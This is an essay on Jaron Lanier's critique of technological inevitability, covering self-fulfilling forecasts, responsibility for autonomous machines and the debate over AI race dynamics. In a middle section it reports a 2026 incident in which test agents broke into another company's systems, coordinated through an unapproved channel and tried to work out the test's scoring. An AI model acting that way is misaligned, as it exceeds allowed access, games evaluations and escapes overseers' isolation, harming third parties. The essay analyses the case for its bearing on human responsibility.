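In the extract that McCarty circulated, Dennett asked Lanier whether the cybernetic totalists were "just hopelessly wrong", because their dream was impossible, or were cheerleaders whom people must not follow because they might succeed. A critic who makes both complaints seems to be warning people against something that cannot happen. Joy made only the second complaint.

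Dennett thought the best reading of the manifesto was that the totalists are wrong, but that if people take them seriously, they will end up creating something evil that is not what the totalists dreamed of. This fits most of what Lanier wrote. He didn't expect superintelligent machines, but he did expect belief in them to produce bad programs, people who shape their lives to suit those programs, and an ideology built into software that everyone has to use. Dennett's reading also makes the prophecy claim consistent with brittle software, because the prophecy comes true through a loss of control rather than through machine intelligence.

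To the extent that better software lets machines do what the totalists expected, their dream is no longer impossible, and Lanier's warning becomes much more like Joy's.

Dennett compared the manifesto with *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) by Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot ELIZA, and found a similar tension in that book. Weizenbaum had "important, reasoned criticisms" to offer, Dennett wrote, but he soon had a crowd of admirers who understood almost nothing about computers and heard only a voice on their side "against the Godless Machines". Dennett warned Lanier that the same people would love his message but were not his friends. This warning does not address Lanier's argument.

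Weizenbaum had made the responsibility argument before Lanier, and in sharper words. He called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience" and said it removed responsibility from everyone who believed in it. He was writing about scientists and officials who spoke of computers as though no one had decided to use them. He also thought that large programs, patched by many people over many years, had become impossible for anyone to understand, so the people who relied on them could no longer say why a result was right. His remedy was narrower than Lanier's. He held that people should not give computers tasks that require wisdom, even if computers became able to perform them.

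When Weizenbaum died in March 2008, the technology writer Nicholas Carr wrote about him on Edge (Carr 2008). The page lists two commenters, Lanier and Kevin Kelly, who disagreed about whether technology has a direction.

### How people keep a forecast true

Before Lanier wrote, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie had examined whether prophecies about technology fulfil themselves. In *Knowing Machines*, he objected to the economists' term "natural trajectory" because it suggests that a technology, like a thrown stone, needs only a first push from people and then continues without them. He accepted that technologies follow persistent patterns and that a pattern has momentum, but "never momentum of its own". A pattern persists partly because engineers, managers and investors believe that it will.

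His most detailed case was the supercomputer. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry broadly agreed on how quickly speed would rise, for example that it would grow tenfold every five years, or double every eighteen months. Designers used such estimates to decide how fast their next machine had to be to keep up with competitors. The designer of the ETA 10 told MacKenzie that he had decided to make it ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert told the designer to expect a fourfold gain from better components, so he used several processors at once to get the remaining factor of 2.5.

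The forecast also limited designers' ambitions. A much faster machine would have been riskier and more expensive, and few supercomputers cost more than $20 million. So designers aimed for the expected speed, which had become the standard for a realistic goal.

MacKenzie's other cases are closer to Lanier's worry. Some managers disliked mechanisation, as many workers did, but mechanised because they assumed rival firms would. Some people thought more accurate nuclear missiles were dangerous, because accuracy might tempt a country to strike first. These critics often felt unable to oppose the missiles, because they assumed greater accuracy was inevitable and no arms control agreement could stop it. MacKenzie thought their failure to oppose it helped make it possible.

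Supercomputer designers believed the forecast and worked to meet it, so they hardly abdicated responsibility, while opponents of accurate missiles believed the forecast and gave up. Lanier's prophecy claim fits the missile case well but the supercomputer case poorly, although he made it about technologies whose builders were enthusiasts.

Moore's law was the obvious case to study next, but MacKenzie complained that hardly anyone had published research on its causes. Mollick (2006) took up the question and described the law as a key example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, which foreign competition had helped establish as fact in the industry. Gordon Moore came to a similar view. According to Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, he told an interviewer that the term had embarrassed him for a long time, but that he relaxed once the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry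 rather than just recording its progress".

In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explained how the chip industry kept Moore's law true. Different companies supply the machines and materials for each step of making a chip, and no company can change its step unless the others change theirs. Because they all must begin years in advance, they needed a shared target. The industry therefore wrote Moore's law into a document, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, with goals for nearly every part of the process. The people whose work kept the law true experienced it as something imposed on them. Even the heads of chip companies felt that they had no choice, Mody wrote, because they believed that their partners and competitors had none.

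This strongly supports the prophecy claim for hardware, but the support has limits. MacKenzie said that many widely held predictions turn out false and that the material world helps determine which patterns can last. The chip industry later ran into such material limits, even though demand for faster chips continued. In 2015 Intel's chief executive said the company was taking about two and a half years, instead of two, to move from one generation of chips to the next, and in 2016 the industry published the last edition of its roadmap.

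A prediction about artificial intelligence can attract money and talent and still fail, because belief can't make a method work. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason and converse. The United States and Britain feared falling behind and started large programmes of their own. Companies invested too, but by the early 1990s none of them had built the machines.

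Kelly takes the opposite view from MacKenzie and Mody. He has argued that Moore's law comes from the materials themselves, so people can do little to speed it up or slow it down. In The Technium, Kelly describes a curve that had pointed to a Moon landing about a third of a century earlier than science-fiction writers such as Arthur C. Clarke expected. He asks whether the curve was a self-fulfilling prophecy or had revealed a trend rooted in technology. Later events suggest that the trend depended on political decisions. President Kennedy decided in 1961 to pursue a landing, and at its peak in 1966 NASA was spending over 4% of the federal budget. The government then cut the funding, and for the next fifty years nobody travelled noticeably faster than the Apollo astronauts.

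### Answering for what one cannot control

The abdication claim needs a different kind of test, because it equates machine autonomy with the abdication of human responsibility. Each can occur without the other. A landing system has a degree of autonomy when it lands an aeroplane without the pilot's hands on the controls, but the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator all remain answerable for it. An official who signs whatever a colleague puts on the desk has abdicated responsibility without any machine.

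Lanier might answer that the landing system is not truly autonomous, since people specified what it should do. The harder case is a machine whose makers could not have predicted what it did. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in a 2004 paper, *The responsibility gap*, that learning machines create this problem. People are usually responsible only for what they can foresee and control. If a machine learns its behaviour after it leaves the factory, its maker cannot foresee or control what it does, so in some cases it would be unjust to blame anyone. Lanier and Matthias both tie responsibility to control, but Lanier concluded that people must be in control because they stay responsible, while Matthias concluded that nobody may be responsible when people lose control.

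The law has long held people responsible for things they could no longer control. An American jury convicted Morris in 1990 for releasing a program that he then tried and failed to stop. The next year an appeals court held that the prosecution had to show only that he meant to gain access without permission, not that he meant to do damage. Liability can go further and apply even to someone who was not careless. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had hired competent contractors and was not himself at fault, but the court still made him pay, on the principle that whoever brings something onto his land that will do harm if it escapes keeps it there at his own risk.

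These cases raise the question of responsibility for earlier choices. Someone who cannot control a thing now may have been able to decide whether to create it, where to keep it and how closely to watch it. Ordinary morality treats drunk drivers the same way, since they may be unable to steer but could have left the car at home.

The question became a practical one in July 2026, when agents made by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. According to its incident report, OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably behind the attack until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended and four days after Hugging Face had announced it. METR's investigation found that hundreds of agents had taken part and had coordinated through an unapproved channel, although the test should have isolated them from one another.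 They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

Lanier's account of control fits this case poorly. The agents quickly did something new without anyone directing them to, a kind of outcome he left off his list. Their autonomy was also more than an abdication by OpenAI, because METR could explain what happened only by examining how the agents reasoned and worked together.

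Lanier's account of responsibility holds up much better, since the blame went to the company. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and began to rewrite its safety rules. Investigators treated the agents' reasoning as evidence about a failure of isolation and supervision, which were jobs for people. These political and corporate responses do not decide who would owe damages to whom. They also hold only the company responsible, whereas Lanier wrote about individuals. Working out which employee made which decision about a test of more than a thousand agents is another case of the problem of many hands.

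Lanier's abdication claim is false as he stated it, but his moral conclusion still holds. People can lose control of a machine and still be responsible for it. Denying that they can lose control weakens the case for responsibility, because it distracts from the decisions they make while they still have a choice.

### "The future of AI is already written"

The clearest recent defence of inevitability comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company set up in 2025 to automate the whole economy. Two of them had worked on the Epoch AI estimate of algorithmic progress. In *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), they call the choice between building agents that replace workers entirely and building tools that help them "a false choice". They argue that agents that fully replace human labour will inevitably appear because they will be so much more useful than tools.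 In their view, the only real choice is whether to hasten these agents or wait while others build them.

They reason that physical constraints and economic incentives have already largely fixed the course of civilisation, so people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". In their view, people discover technologies rather than freely invent them. The usual evidence is simultaneous invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876.

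The founders had faced the opposing view when they announced the company. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor, and Fortune reports that others criticized Epoch's research for feeding into the work of the leading AI companies. Such blame assumes that he could have acted differently and that doing so would have mattered.

Both sides can appeal to an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take it, and the weapons may arrive sooner. Someone who counts only results should tell George to accept. Williams objected that this ignores each person's special responsibility for what he himself does, a view close to Lanier's. But the example fits Mechanize poorly, since George would take the job to slow the work down,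 while the founders propose to speed it up.

If the outcome is certain and only the date is open, they are responsible for the date. They can't take credit for bringing forward the benefits of automation and decline responsibility for bringing forward the harms. A few years might matter a great deal if societies need time to prepare.

The phrase "regardless of what choices we make" also goes further than determinism. An ancient argument held that a sick man need not call the doctor, because fate has already settled whether he will recover. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that fate might have settled that he would recover by calling the doctor. An outcome can be certain because of what people will choose, and they are as responsible for it as for anything else they do. To remove responsibility, the founders need the stronger claim that the result would be the same whatever anyone chose.

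France and Germany provide evidence against a strong version of that claim. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. The two countries are neighbours with similar wealth, and public opinion and policy account for much of the difference. Barnett and his colleagues could reply that somebody still invented the reactor. Their thesis is much stronger about which technologies people discover than about which ones a society uses, and full automation of the economy would require use on an enormous scale.

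Luke Drago, who is also a founder of an AI company, Workshop Labs, rejects the determinism of Mechanize's essay in *Technocalvinism*. His title alludes to John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved. Lanier made the same comparison in 2000, when he accused his colleagues of believing in "historical predestination". Drago defends "differential" development, which means speeding up some technologies relative to others. In doing so, he concedes that the general advance of technology may be hard to stop and claims only that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive, which Mechanize denies.

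Keller, who shares much of the founders' outlook, also objects. In *Water Above the Ocean*, he calls himself a "technodeterminist" compared with most people, and thinks one can largely predict what a society is like from how it produces things. Growing rice, for example, requires irrigation, which someone has to fund and control. But he complains that Mechanize gives only a paragraph and a half, without evidence, to its belief that a highly automated world will be very good by default. His determinism is about how technology shapes society, while Mechanize's thesis also covers which technologies appear. Anyone who thinks technology shapes society, but doubts that its development is predetermined, has an especially strong reason to choose technologies carefully.

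### Slow adoption as a source of choice

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument on the other side in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the Internet, and they expected AI to be just as transformative. They used the phrase to describe present AI, predict its future and recommend how to treat it. Like Lanier before them, they rejected technological determinism, and in particular the idea that AI is an agent in determining its own future.

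Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished inventing a method from building products with it and from adopting those products, which is slow. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange buildings and retrain workers. If AI spreads at a similar speed, institutions will have time to make rules and correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought companies would have commercial reasons to keep AI under control, since systems that nobody can control make too many errors to be worth using. They expected more and more human work to consist of supervising AI.

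Narayanan and Kapoor's view leaves much room for choice because adoption is slow, as Lanier's did because software was poor. Faster adoption would leave less room, and slow adoption does not protect against harm that occurs before release. The attack on Hugging Face took place during a test, before the agents' customers had anything to decide. Narayanan and Kapoor had called catastrophic misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers never intended, the most speculative of the risks they discussed. The attack was not a catastrophe, and an ordinary failure to isolate a test explains much of it. But Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that the decisive choices lie with the many organisations that use AI, and in this case the people who could have prevented the harm all worked at one developer.

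### Calls to slow down

Kurzweil thought the pace of technology was fixed but its outcome still open, and the chief executives of AI companies used to talk in much the same way. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the technology's progress "inexorable" and wrote that its makers could steer it but not stop it. The following February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company with that rule treats its rivals' speed as something it cannot change, and its rivals can treat its speed the same way. Mody's chip makers were in the same position, though most of them were happy with the result.

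In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei treats the pace of AI development as something people can decide. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace between companies, then cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match this, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The proposal assumes that companies can jointly choose a pace that each would find hard to choose alone.

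Some employees assumed that one person's choice matters. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that month before his shares in the company vested and warned that AI could kill everyone. In October, former employees of AI companies gave evidence to the New York City Council. Mechanize's founders would say that such people can be replaced, and they may be right about the research. But a resignation can also change what others believe is settled, and if MacKenzie is right about missiles, those beliefs help keep a trend going.

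Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with Amodei and implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example was a company choosing to slow down, so he was not claiming that the pace was inevitable either.

Whether talk of inevitability makes a race worse depends on what the companies stand to gain. Suppose two companies can each go slowly or race, and each values the outcomes as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

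| What the company does | The other goes slowly | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Goes slowly | 3 | 0 |
| Races, small prize for winning | 2 | 1 |
| Races, large prize for winning | 4 | 1 |

Let p be one company's estimate of the chance that the other will go slowly. Going slowly is then worth 3p on average. With a small prize, racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so the company should go slowly if p is more than one half. Lanier's prophecy claim is right in this case. If everyone says the race is inevitable, p falls below one half, and both companies race and end up with 1 instead of 3. With a large prize, racing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is always more than 3p. Both companies then race even if each is certain that the other will not, so changing what people believe does no good unless someone also changes the rewards.

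Mechanize's essay assumes something like the large prize, since its founders think full automation is so useful that someone will always pursue it. Amodei's evaluators would help most if the prize is small, because they could show each company what the other is doing. If it is large, only the later steps in his proposal could be enough, because a binding agreement or a law can make companies lose more by racing than they gain. OpenAI's conduct that summer is some evidence that companies don't always gain more by racing. By its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026), it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August without waiting for its competitors to do the same. But the pause lasted only weeks and came just after its agents had attacked another company, when carrying on as before would have been unusually damaging to OpenAI.

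## The critique's later influence

Lanier never published the other half of his manifesto under that title, but he spent the next 25 years reworking the first. He continued to argue that people make themselves stupid so that machines can look intelligent, and that individuals remain responsible for what technology does. He gradually stopped predicting that bad software would delay the singularity, and argued instead that clever software gets its abilities from people whom nobody credits or pays.

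### From machines to crowds

Lanier's critique first changed in response to Wikipedia. Its editors insisted that he was a film director, although he had made only one short film, and whenever someone corrected the entry, the error was restored within a day. In *Digital Maoism*, Lanier (2006) objected to the growing belief that a crowd is wiser than any person once software has pooled its contributions, though not to Wikipedia as an experiment.

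Lanier himself drew the parallel with artificial intelligence, writing that in both cases people presume a new kind of mind has arrived or soon will, and lower their standards to make it look smart. His example was popurls, a site that collected links from other link-collecting sites. On 27 May 2006 it featured a student's record-breaking ice-cream headache, while an earthquake in Java that killed more than 5,000 people appeared far down its listings. One day's listings on one website are weak evidence, but Lanier had also seen the habit spread to the institutions that hired him as a consultant. They now asked him to fill in surveys and edit group documents, and he thought nervous employees liked this because nobody had to answer for the result.

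Lanier acknowledged that crowds are sometimes brilliant. When students guess how many jellybeans are in a jar, the average is usually very close. He thought a crowd does well when it doesn't set its own question, when a simple result such as a number can show whether the answer is good, and when individuals control the quality of its information. These conditions are more useful than any guidance in the manifesto on when to trust a machine, because readers can apply them to new cases.

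Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, replied that he had no faith in collectives and knew of no prominent Wikipedian who did. Kurzweil had rejected Lanier's earlier label in much the same way. Lanier also noted in passing that people often mentioned Wikipedia as the "startup memory" of future artificial intelligences. That idea turned out to be accurate, as OpenAI later trained GPT-3 on a mixture of text that was 3% Wikipedia.

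By 2010, Lanier was using "cybernetic totalists" for a different set of people. *It's like poetry, they rhyme*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, reprints a long passage from *You Are Not a Gadget* in which he uses the term alongside "digital Maoists". It included artificial intelligence researchers, but also Linux programmers, file-sharers and campaigners for looser copyright, few of whom needed an opinion on whether computers would overtake humanity. Lanier kept the comparison with Marx and Freud and still treated the singularity as an eschatology. He added the "noosphere", a collective mind that some people expected to emerge from the users of the web.

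Lanier admitted that he was painting with a broad brush, and said he worried less about the technologists' own minds than about the people who used their tools. Calling the technologists a tribe made his label vaguer than it had been in 2000, when Fabulich could go through six numbered beliefs and say which he held. The main subject of *You Are Not a Gadget* was the individual author. Kevin Kelly had written of a "moral imperative" to merge the world's books into one, and according to the magazine *America*, Lanier feared that this would crush individual writers.

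### The people behind the translation

In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), Lanier extended his complaint about lost authorship into an economic argument. He compared Kodak, which employed more than 140,000 people at its peak, with Instagram, which had thirteen employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars in 2012. In his view, Instagram was worth so much because millions of people contributed to it without pay. He proposed that companies make tiny payments to people whenever they profit from their data. The comparison exaggerates the loss of jobs, since Kodak's employees made film and cameras, while Instagram's users depend on phone makers and network operators that also employ many people.

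*The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014) uses machine translation as an example. For decades, researchers had tried and failed to write a compact program that would translate between languages from dictionaries and rules. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere found that a program could translate by matching phrases against a huge collection of existing translations. Lanier loved the result. But because language keeps changing, the companies had to collect fresh examples every day from translators who didn't know about it and whose pay was falling. He argued that the program still depended on translators, whereas the car had made buggy-whip makers unnecessary.

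Individual translators lack the power to demand payment, because a system that learns from millions of examples works almost as well without any one person's. Lanier came to see this as a bargaining problem. In 2018, he and the economist Glen Weyl, who worked with him at Microsoft, proposed that people form "mediators of individual data", organisations that would negotiate for their members as unions do. That year they and three co-authors also published *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* in an economics journal.

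Lanier later gave his religious comparison an economic purpose as well. He wrote that priests had often told people to serve a god when they were really serving the priesthood, and that translators were likewise helping "the AI" while the computers' owners got rich. In the manifesto, he had accused believers of fooling themselves. Here he also considered who profits from the belief, which doesn't depend on whether the software works. This later argument doesn't settle whether the belief is true, since a real superintelligence could enrich its owners too.

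Lanier and Weyl reduced the six beliefs to roughly one in their 2020 *Wired* article, *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology*. They defined the ideology as the view that systems designed by a small technical elite can and should become autonomous from most of humanity, and eventually replace it. They left out Darwin, Moore's law and the dispute over whether experience is real. This makes the charge easier to test against a company's stated aims, and it means the charge can apply to someone who has no view about the nature of the mind.

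### Tracing an answer back to its authors

Lanier had once expected brittle software to save humanity from the robots. In his April 2023 New Yorker article *There Is No A.I.*, he instead welcomed programs like GPT-4 because they were less rigid. He hoped they would end the misery of watching someone at a doctor's front desk struggle to enter what the software requires. He described such a program as a version of Wikipedia with far more data, combined using statistics, and therefore as a form of social collaboration.

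Lanier did not claim to have proved this, and the essay's title is stronger than its argument. He wrote that his position was not that people awaiting a deeper intelligence were wrong, "but that we can't be sure", so people could choose how to classify the software. He had reasoned similarly in 2000, when he excluded computers from his circle of empathy on faith.

Lanier also came to take the worst fears about AI more seriously. In 2014 he had called talk of an existential threat a "non-optimal" way of expressing anxiety about technology. In 2023 he wrote that bad design or bad use of AI could lead to human extinction, and that treating the software as a creature made this more likely. He told UnHerd that, unlike his colleagues, he thought the way people describe a technology affects how well they can handle it, which is a milder and more defensible version of the self-fulfilling prophecy.

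Lanier's remedy was "data dignity", keeping a record of who made what so that a company can credit and perhaps pay the people whose work most shaped an output. If someone asked for an animated film of their children among talking cats in an oil-painting world, a calculation would identify the painters, cat portraitists and voice actors whose work mattered most. The same records would explain bad behaviour, for instance by showing that a menacing chatbot had drawn on a particular soap opera. UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), a recording of a talk on the essay, calls this a "figure/ground inversion", in which the contributors replace the AI as the collaborators.

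Researchers can do part of this. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic estimated how much a model's answer would change if a given passage had appeared once more in its training text. Some passages mattered much more than others, but an answer rarely came from just a handful of them. In larger models, the influential passages often shared a theme with the answer rather than its wording. Explaining an answer by one soap opera will therefore often be too simple.

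The size of each payment also depends on how many people share the money. If a company with $10 billion in revenue set aside a tenth of it, it could pay $2 each to 500 million people whose writing helped teach the model grammar, or $1,000 each to a million special contributors. The New Yorker essay mentions the debate over how many people to pay, and Lanier suggested starting with the few special contributors and adding others as unions and guilds took part. He doubted that the scheme could ever support a whole society, but he preferred it to a universal basic income, which he thought would put everyone on the dole to preserve the idea of a black-box intelligence.

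One of Lanier's reasons for looking to people rather than to the model's own workings has weakened. He wrote that a large model contains no definite representation of what it wants or is doing, just "a giant ocean of jello". In 2024 Anthropic's researchers extracted millions of recognisable features from one of its models, including some connected with deception, and changed the model's behaviour by turning individual features up. This is far from a full account of the model, but it shows more identifiable structure than Lanier supposed.

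Jaron Lanier's conclusions have changed little since. His website lists two articles from spring 2025, *Your A.I. Lover Will Change You* in The New Yorker and a piece in *Nature* on the "dangerous fantasies" behind the pursuit of superintelligence. The first title repeats his old point about the Turing test, that the person may be the one who changes. In May 2026 he gave podcast interviews called *They're Creating a Future Nobody Wants* and *The AI Future Where Humans Get Paid to be Creative*. He has made these arguments while working for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and has called Sam Altman a friend. His position makes the criticism braver in one way, but a company that sells AI as an assistant has little reason to object to the claim that AI is only a tool.

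### What the people worried about AI made of him

In autumn 2008, Lanier talked for almost an hour and a half with Eliezer Yudkowsky on Bloggingheads, a site for video conversations. Yudkowsky, then of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had spent years arguing that a superhuman AI could destroy humanity unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals. *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* (2008) lists topics including the IQ test, whether machines can be people, and Clippy, the cartoon paper clip that offered unwanted help in Microsoft Word.

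Lanier thought belief in artificial intelligence produces software like Clippy. Yudkowsky's side uses a different example, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2003. He imagined a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paper-clip factories because people gave it no goal except making as many paper clips as possible. The danger of overrating a weak machine, as with Clippy, and the danger of underrating a strong one, as in Bostrom's example, could both be real at the same time.

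Much of the conversation was about consciousness. In the transcript in *It's like poetry, they rhyme*, Yudkowsky asks whether Lanier would lose or gain something if someone explained consciousness to him tomorrow. Lanier calls the question absurd and says he doesn't know what consciousness is, but doesn't think it is a machine. After Lanier compares arguing with Yudkowsky to arguing with a fundamentalist, Yudkowsky answers that someone who doesn't know how a thing works has no grounds for being sure that nobody can explain it, and that forbidding an explanation is religion.

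Yudkowsky thought Lanier was presenting ignorance as knowledge. Lanier thought Yudkowsky had missed how experience differs from everything else science studies, and repeated his earlier reply to Dennett about illusions. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument, because that reply shows that experience exists but not that it must stay unexplained. Even if Lanier had been right, this would not have made anyone safer, because a machine can be dangerous without feeling anything.

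Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, replied to Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* on Edge in 2014. Lanier had asked readers to imagine cheap drones that kill people, sent out first by teenagers and then by an AI. He argued that the drones were the problem in both cases, and that fear of the AI distracted people from the political work of controlling the drones. Russell answered that a program that is very good at reaching a goal will often push whatever the goal leaves out to an extreme, and people may care about the things left out. He said this danger has nothing to do with machines becoming conscious.

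The drone example omits the problem Russell raises. Police can arrest or deter teenagers, and teenagers get bored, but a capable program pursuing a goal might find ways round each control, including controls on drones. Lanier's advice remains good for any weapon that people already recognise as a weapon.

Neither Lanier nor Yudkowsky signed the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Lanier found the idea too hazy, because nobody had said what progress would allow the pause to end. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little, and wrote in *Time* that governments should shut such training down indefinitely.

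### Two arguments about who counts as a humanist

The LessWrong post compares the 2008 conversation with a 2021 quarrel between Weyl and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who admired Yudkowsky. Weyl had criticised technocrats, experts who design policies without the people who will live under them. Alexander thought this criticism would discourage good experts from challenging bad policies. He trusted his patients almost completely about how they felt, but much less about what was causing it. Weyl thought Alexander was ignoring a real difference between two traditions of design, and illustrated it with contrasting pairs such as Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing, and Marvin Minsky.

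*It's like poetry, they rhyme* notes that Yudkowsky and Alexander both answered, in effect, that they were humanists too, and that neither side could define the difference. It proposes a scoring system in which a person gets one point each for believing in the singularity as an ideology, for campus imperialism, and for spending at least half their time on AI, and loses a point for helping to augment human intellect. Anyone with two or more points counts as a cybernetic totalist. Kurzweil scores 3, Yudkowsky 0 or 1, and Alexander at most 0, so the paper concludes that Lanier and Weyl had been criticizing the wrong people.

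The author admits to bias, and the third criterion would count against someone who spends all day trying to make AI safe. The fourth is the most interesting and the hardest to apply. Engelbart wanted computers to augment people's minds without replacing them, but the same program can do both. The translation software in Lanier's example helps an office worker read a foreign memo and replaces the translator who would have read it for her.

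### Critics who came to similar conclusions

*The TESCREAL bundle*, a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday* by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, makes the best-known recent case against singularity thinking as an ideology. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a movement that hopes for immortality and the settlement of space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap in members and ideas, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and supplied the goal of building artificial general intelligence, a system able to do almost anything a person can.

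The overlap with Lanier is large, since readers on the extropians' mailing list had recognised the first three of these movements as his targets in 2000. Gebru and Torres also group people who long for superintelligence with people who dread it, as Lanier had in 2014. But they appear not to cite him, and they argue by tracing the movements' lineage and asking who gains power, whereas Lanier argued from a theory of what people are. They also conclude, as he did not, that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, so developers should build systems with defined tasks.

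Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's "TESCREAL" bundle has the same weakness as Lanier's list. The blogger Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), objected that it lumps together groups that disagree. Transhumanism's links with eugenics, for example through the biologist Julian Huxley, who promoted both, help explain where the ideas came from, but they don't show whether a general AI is possible or whether it would be dangerous.

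*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argues that the dominant vision of AI treats intelligence as autonomous when it is social, and directs effort towards imitating people instead of helping them work together. Lanier's influence here came through Weyl, who co-wrote the paper a year after his *Wired* article with Lanier.

The evidence that Lanier influenced the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, is weaker. In a chapter on "the AGI mythology", the institute complains that companies present general AI as the next step after language models with little proof of how big a step that is. Lanier made the same point in 2014, when he said that accelerating does not bring a traveller to a goal soon if nobody knows how far away it is, but anyone looking at a forecast might think of this. The evidence is similarly weak for the physicist Adam Becker's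 *More Everything Forever* (2025). Farrell (2025) writes in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* that the book opens with Yudkowsky and his hopes for immortality and unimaginable wealth, but writers who criticise the same few people will often make the same remarks.

### Dennett on counterfeit people

Daniel Dennett, who had told Lanier in 2000 to grow up, later reached some similar conclusions. In an essay for *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection edited by Brockman, Dennett wrote that people need intelligent tools, not artificial conscious colleagues. He described current AI as parasitic on human intelligence, feeding on whatever human authors have produced. He still thought a conscious machine was possible in principle, but he considered it undesirable and warned against mistaking the AI that people could build for one.

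In May 2023, less than a month after *There Is No A.I.*, Dennett published "The Problem With Counterfeit People" in *The Atlantic*. He argued that programs that can pass for human online were the most dangerous artefacts in history, because they could destroy the trust a free society depends on. People naturally treat anything that talks sensibly as a person with beliefs and desires. He wanted governments to outlaw making counterfeit people or passing them on, as they do with counterfeit money, and to require a hidden mark like the one that stops photocopiers from copying banknotes.

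Lanier had reported near-agreement among his colleagues that companies should label communications from artificial people, and had called for records of where digital material came from. Dennett later wanted nearly the same rule, though he doesn't seem to have mentioned Lanier. Lanier refused to regard a machine as a person partly because he thought science cannot explain experience. Dennett thought it can, and concluded from this that today's chatbots lacked what a person has. Their agreement on the rule despite this dispute is good evidence that it does not depend on settling what consciousness is.

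### How far the name travelled

Fabulich predicted in 2000 that "cybernetic totalism" would never catch on, and he was mostly right. The term appears mainly in writing about Lanier. The press item that Edge reposted as *Q & A With Jaron Lanier* (2006) uses it to introduce him, and Edge's *Man Versus Machine* (2008) quotes his lines on responsibility during that autumn's financial crisis. The LessWrong post adopts the term "for lack of a more charitable" one. Machine-written encyclopedia entries on the phrase now exist, but they are not evidence that people use it.

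Scholars have used other terms for the first belief in Lanier's essay. David Golumbia called a similar view "computationalism" in *The Cultural Logic of Computation* (2009), and Yuval Noah Harari used "dataism" in *Homo Deus* for the idea that the universe consists of flows of data. Citations of the essay are hard to total because it circulated under two titles and in several versions. It almost certainly has far fewer than *You Are Not a Gadget*, where most later readers would have encountered the idea. Among economists, the proposal to treat data as labour is probably better known than the essay or the book.
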